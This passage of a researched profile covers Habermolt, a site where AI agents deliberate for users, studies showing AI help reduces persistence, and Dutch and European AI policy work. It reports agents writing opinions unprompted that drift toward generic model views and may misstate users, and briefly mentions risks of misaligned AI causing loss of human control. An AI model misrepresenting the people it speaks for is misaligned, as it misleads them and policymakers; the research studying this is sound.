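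Developers can test an agent against this definition by running a discussion once with the person and once with the agent, then comparing the results. But the test is easy to pass in large groups. One member among a thousand rarely changes the outcome, so even an agent that misstated Ann's views would usually pass. If the same model represents everybody and makes the same mistake each time, the errors add up, and a test that replaces one person at a time would miss them.

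### Habermolt

Joseph Low, Oscar Duys, Claude Formanek, Bakker and Lewis Hammond built Habermolt, a public website where such agents deliberate. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a plain-text memory of the user's views, which it brings to every discussion. The user sets how often the agent looks for new discussions. The agent joins a discussion if it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion without asking the user first. A user can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews the user in detail about the topic.

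The agents also draft the candidate statements. Any agent that finds an important position missing can add one, and every agent ranks all the candidates. The site picks the winner using the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. Discussions have no rounds, so a new statement can arrive after other agents have finished ranking. The site then places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents return, and recalculates the winner.

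By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low, Bakker and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity does not seem to come from one particular model. A longer memory did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

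These figures suggest that an agent without fresh instructions gives the opinions a language model would give regardless of the user. However, the comparison is uneven, with 766 opinions from memory and only 33 from topic interviews. People who complete an interview on a topic may also hold more unusual views about it. Variety is only an indirect sign of accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge, because an agent could express an unusual opinion that its user does not hold.

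### Representative or actionable statements

A winning statement should be representative, so participants recognise their views in it, and actionable, so a policymaker could work from it. Low, Bakker and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, using data from ten discussions. Two AI judges assessed how often each agent's profile fitted the new statement better than a standard statement written by a language model in a single step. They also rated how actionable the new statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

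| | Representative, judge 1 | Representative, judge 2 | Actionable, judge 1 | Actionable, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Of the ten methods, Habermolt's produced the most representative statements, and a single model instructed to be specific produced the most actionable ones. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off, since a statement close to everyone's views stays general, while one that names an authority and a deadline will lose some supporters. They had worried that agents would distort their users' views to write winning statements, but methods that separated writing from ranking did worse.

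The size of the trade-off depends on the judge. The first judge's scores make the specific statement far less representative of the participants than Habermolt's own, while the second's make it almost as representative and much more useful. Both judges were language models, and ratings from the users themselves would be better evidence. As a compromise, the researchers suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific, though the participants would then need a chance to reject the new version.

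### Corrections that few people make

Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. Each week the site also emails them the action that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and submitted an opinion ever revised one. It is unclear from these numbers whether the other 83 were satisfied or never looked.

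When someone does correct the memory, the change affects only what the agent writes afterwards. Its opinions in earlier discussions stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. Low, Bakker and colleagues propose splitting the memory into separate entries and recording which contributions each one shaped, so that a correction could update all of them. They also propose asking users whether they are correcting the agent's mistake or have changed their own minds.

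Delegation also means that people miss most of the arguments that might change their views. A user may not know which discussions their agent has joined. Someone who later reads the winning statement may still learn from it, but the site provides no way to tell whether a change of view came from the deliberation or something else.

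## Experiments on reliance on AI, and public positions on AI policy

People who send an agent to a Habermolt discussion don't have to think the issue through themselves. Bakker has also studied how hard people try on their own after an AI has done their work for a while. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University is the first author, and Bakker is the fourth of five. Persistence here means attempting a problem instead of skipping it.

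### Fractions with and without an assistant

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which started with calculations such as 5/6 − 1/3 and progressed to three-step problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant, and everyone did the last three problems alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers and pay did not depend on results, so the researchers took skipping a problem as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

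On those three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74%. The AI group skipped 20% and the control group 11%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed controls who couldn't do fractions, while people in the AI group who couldn't do them could stay in by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gap.

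The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected the problem by giving everyone three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared. The researchers excluded 41 people from each group who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. They also gave the controls a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems and removed it before the final test, so that both groups saw their screen change. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the controls 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. This experiment was larger and better controlled than the first one on fractions, and it supports a modest loss of performance but does not show on its own that people given AI give up more.

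Some of the loss may be missed practice. In both experiments, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared earlier. The controls had already tried it themselves and had seen the solution if they got it wrong, while someone who had copied the answer had less to remember. Liu and colleagues say that, at a minimum, AI help replaces the practice through which people become competent.

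### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved in final test | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| For direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked the AI for answers did worst and skipped the most problems. But they chose to use it this way, and someone who dislikes fractions may be more likely both to ask for answers and to give up later. Liu and colleagues therefore say the pattern is not necessarily causal. They point out that all four groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but those were only three one-step sums, a weak test of how people will cope with harder problems.

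The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant show how much such choices can matter. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the controls, who had also worked without AI, solved 77%. The 12-point difference must therefore come from the kind of person who ignores an available assistant, or from chance in a small group. It is as large as the gap between the controls and the people who asked for answers. A proper test would randomly give some people an assistant that only offers hints and others one that supplies answers.

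### Reading, and what an assistant should do

The third experiment tested reading comprehension. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered one easy question, then five with help from either GPT-5 or a list of general reading tips, then three without help. Among the 168 people left after exclusions, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Both differences were significant, and remained so when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. This experiment is better evidence of reduced persistence than either fraction experiment, though it had the smallest sample of the three.

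Liu and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. People who get answers in seconds may start to expect that speed, so ordinary work feels harder. They may also lose the chance to find out what they can do unaided. A simpler possibility is that participants were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The controls lost their sidebars too, but a page of tips is a much smaller loss than an assistant that answers everything. Because the test came immediately after the AI disappeared, the experiments can't show whether the effect was passing irritation or a lasting change. The researchers say they don't know whether it lasts for hours or builds up over months of use.

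They recommend that developers build AI systems for people's long-term competence as well as their immediate satisfaction, including by having assistants hold back help when a good mentor would. They dismiss changes such as Socratic tutoring, in which the AI asks questions instead of giving answers, as "band-aids", but elsewhere call it an open question whether a Socratic AI could avoid the harm. An earlier trial that they cite, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, suggests that it might help. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version that guided them step by step partly reduced the damage.

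The recommendation is also hard to follow. Before withholding an answer, an assistant has to work out whether the user wants to learn fractions or just needs the result, and most people who ask for an answer probably just want it. Giving people what they ask for now can conflict with what they would want for themselves in a year, and the experiments did not test an assistant that tries to balance the two.

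### What Bakker has said for himself

*Understanding AI's Impact on the Labor Market* (Yassin, 2025), a student's blog post, summarises a three-hour podcast interview with Bakker. According to the post, he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within three to four years. Yassin describes AGI as AI that can do by itself what a person could do in a day. Bakker's reasons were the progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves algorithms. He thought the present stage, in which human researchers work with AI, was probably transitional. He also wanted education to put more weight on critical thinking and problem-solving, because AI could automate many technical skills. The post paraphrases him throughout, so the emphasis may be partly Yassin's.

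In NL Times' *Dutch experts call for ambitious plan to dominate global artificial intelligence race* (2025), Bakker warned that if the Netherlands did nothing, all its companies would use American AI models "until Trump suddenly says we can't use them anymore". He was speaking as co-initiator of the AI Delta Plan with Jelle Prins, who founded the Amsterdam AI company Cradle. The plan is named after the Delta Works, the flood defences the Netherlands built after the North Sea flood of 1953.

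More than fifty experts contributed to the plan, which Vincent Karremans, then caretaker economics minister, had requested. They asked for billions of euros a year, a state secretary for AI, more computing power and a city where companies could test self-driving cars and delivery drones. An AI Impact Institute would study the technology's social, economic and security effects. A second institute, NADI, would be modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA and give teams five years to attempt things that look impossible, such as building a house in a few weeks. That August, Bakker and Prins had published an opinion piece with a title in the same spirit, *Nederland moet inzetten op innovaties die voor velen als sprookjes klinken* (2025), or "The Netherlands must bet on innovations that sound like fairy tales to many people".

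According to DutchNews.nl's *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive* (2025), the experts also worried that highly trained AI specialists were leaving for better opportunities abroad, a description that fits Bakker. They wanted to make it easier for start-ups to dismiss highly paid staff and to give civil servants access to top AI systems. Karremans praised the plan's "very good, concrete points" and supported the idea of a state secretary. A later government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, cites the plan in a footnote along with several other reports.

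### Europe 2031

Bakker co-wrote *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario written as a novella, with six others. Daan Juijn and Stan van Baarsen are listed first. The main character, Caroline, is a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously. In the story, the United States has restricted Europe's access to the best American models by 2031, much as Bakker had warned in the Dutch press. Unemployment and public debt are rising, and the United States and China are pressuring Europe over ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

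In the epilogue, Caroline lists what Europe should have done. It should have created special zones where companies could get data centre permits in three months instead of two years, and invited American firms to build there. A small group of countries, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and the UK, should have bargained together. Employers should have been freer to dismiss people, as in Denmark, with wage insurance and retraining for those who lost their jobs. Caroline thinks Europe could have raised its share of the world's computing capacity from 5% to 15% or 20% in five years.

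That would have been an enormous expansion. Caroline says that world capacity was almost doubling every year. If it doubled exactly, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and Europe would need about 96 times its starting capacity to triple its share. *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, a critical essay on Substack, similarly argues that the 15% target sounds modest but requires an unprecedented build-out.

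Max von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, objects that welcoming Big Tech's data centres would make the dependence the authors fear more likely, and that they hide their assumptions inside a story. The scenario's answer to the first objection is that data centres on European soil give Europe leverage, since Washington would not want American companies to lose them. How much leverage they give depends on what location is worth without ownership. A government can seize a building and the chips in it, but it cannot make an American company send its next model there. Bakker's employer, Google, might also benefit from faster permits. The authors state that they took part in a personal capacity and received no money from the AI industry.

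The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that Europe's AI experts were divided in their reaction. Some believe that Europe must speed up its AI development to have any influence, and others that doing so would sacrifice its safety and sovereignty. Bakker and his six co-authors reject this choice in a joint statement on the Europe 2031 website (2026). They support the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and argue that a stronger Europe could do more to reduce the risks. They also see "a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong". People could misuse it for cyberattacks or biological attacks, a few could gain extreme power through it, or developers could fail to align it with human values. At worst, they write, humanity could die out or permanently lose control over its future. The statement does not say how likely Bakker himself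 thinks such an outcome is.

### Papers and statements with many names

His part in an earlier paper, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, is harder to judge. He is ninth of its eleven authors, and the title page credits Maximilian Negele and Juijn with equal contributions as corresponding authors. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, published the paper in December 2025. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They find it plausible that such systems will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, though with substantial uncertainty. This forecast is more cautious than the one in Yassin's summary of the podcast, but it also sets a higher bar than the tasks of a single day. The executive summary recommends that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, with as much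 political weight as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

Bakker also co-wrote two 2025 papers on AI and democracy that MIT Sloan lists among his publications. He is third author, after Summerfield and Lisa Argyle, of *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* in Nature Human Behaviour. *Democratic AI is Possible* proposes a framework of "democracy levels" for AI, and Bakker is thirteenth of its 14 authors. Aviv Ovadya is the first, and the others include Konya and Thorburn, who worked with Bakker on the project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

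Bakker signed "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement on AI and the economy. MIT Sloan lists him among nine signatories from the school, along with Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Bengt Holmström. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, and sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It began with more than 200 names and was approaching 2,000 within days, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported.

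The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards complementing people, as quoted in Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It is only 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*, and people with very different expectations could sign it. Yann LeCun did, although Yassin's post describes him as a critic of the belief that larger language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

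Economists also disagree about jobs. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists about AI's effect on employment. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) of Fortune that "we are driving in the fog". Bakker's signature therefore shows that he thinks governments and companies should prepare now, but not which policies he would choose or how many jobs he expects AI to replace.
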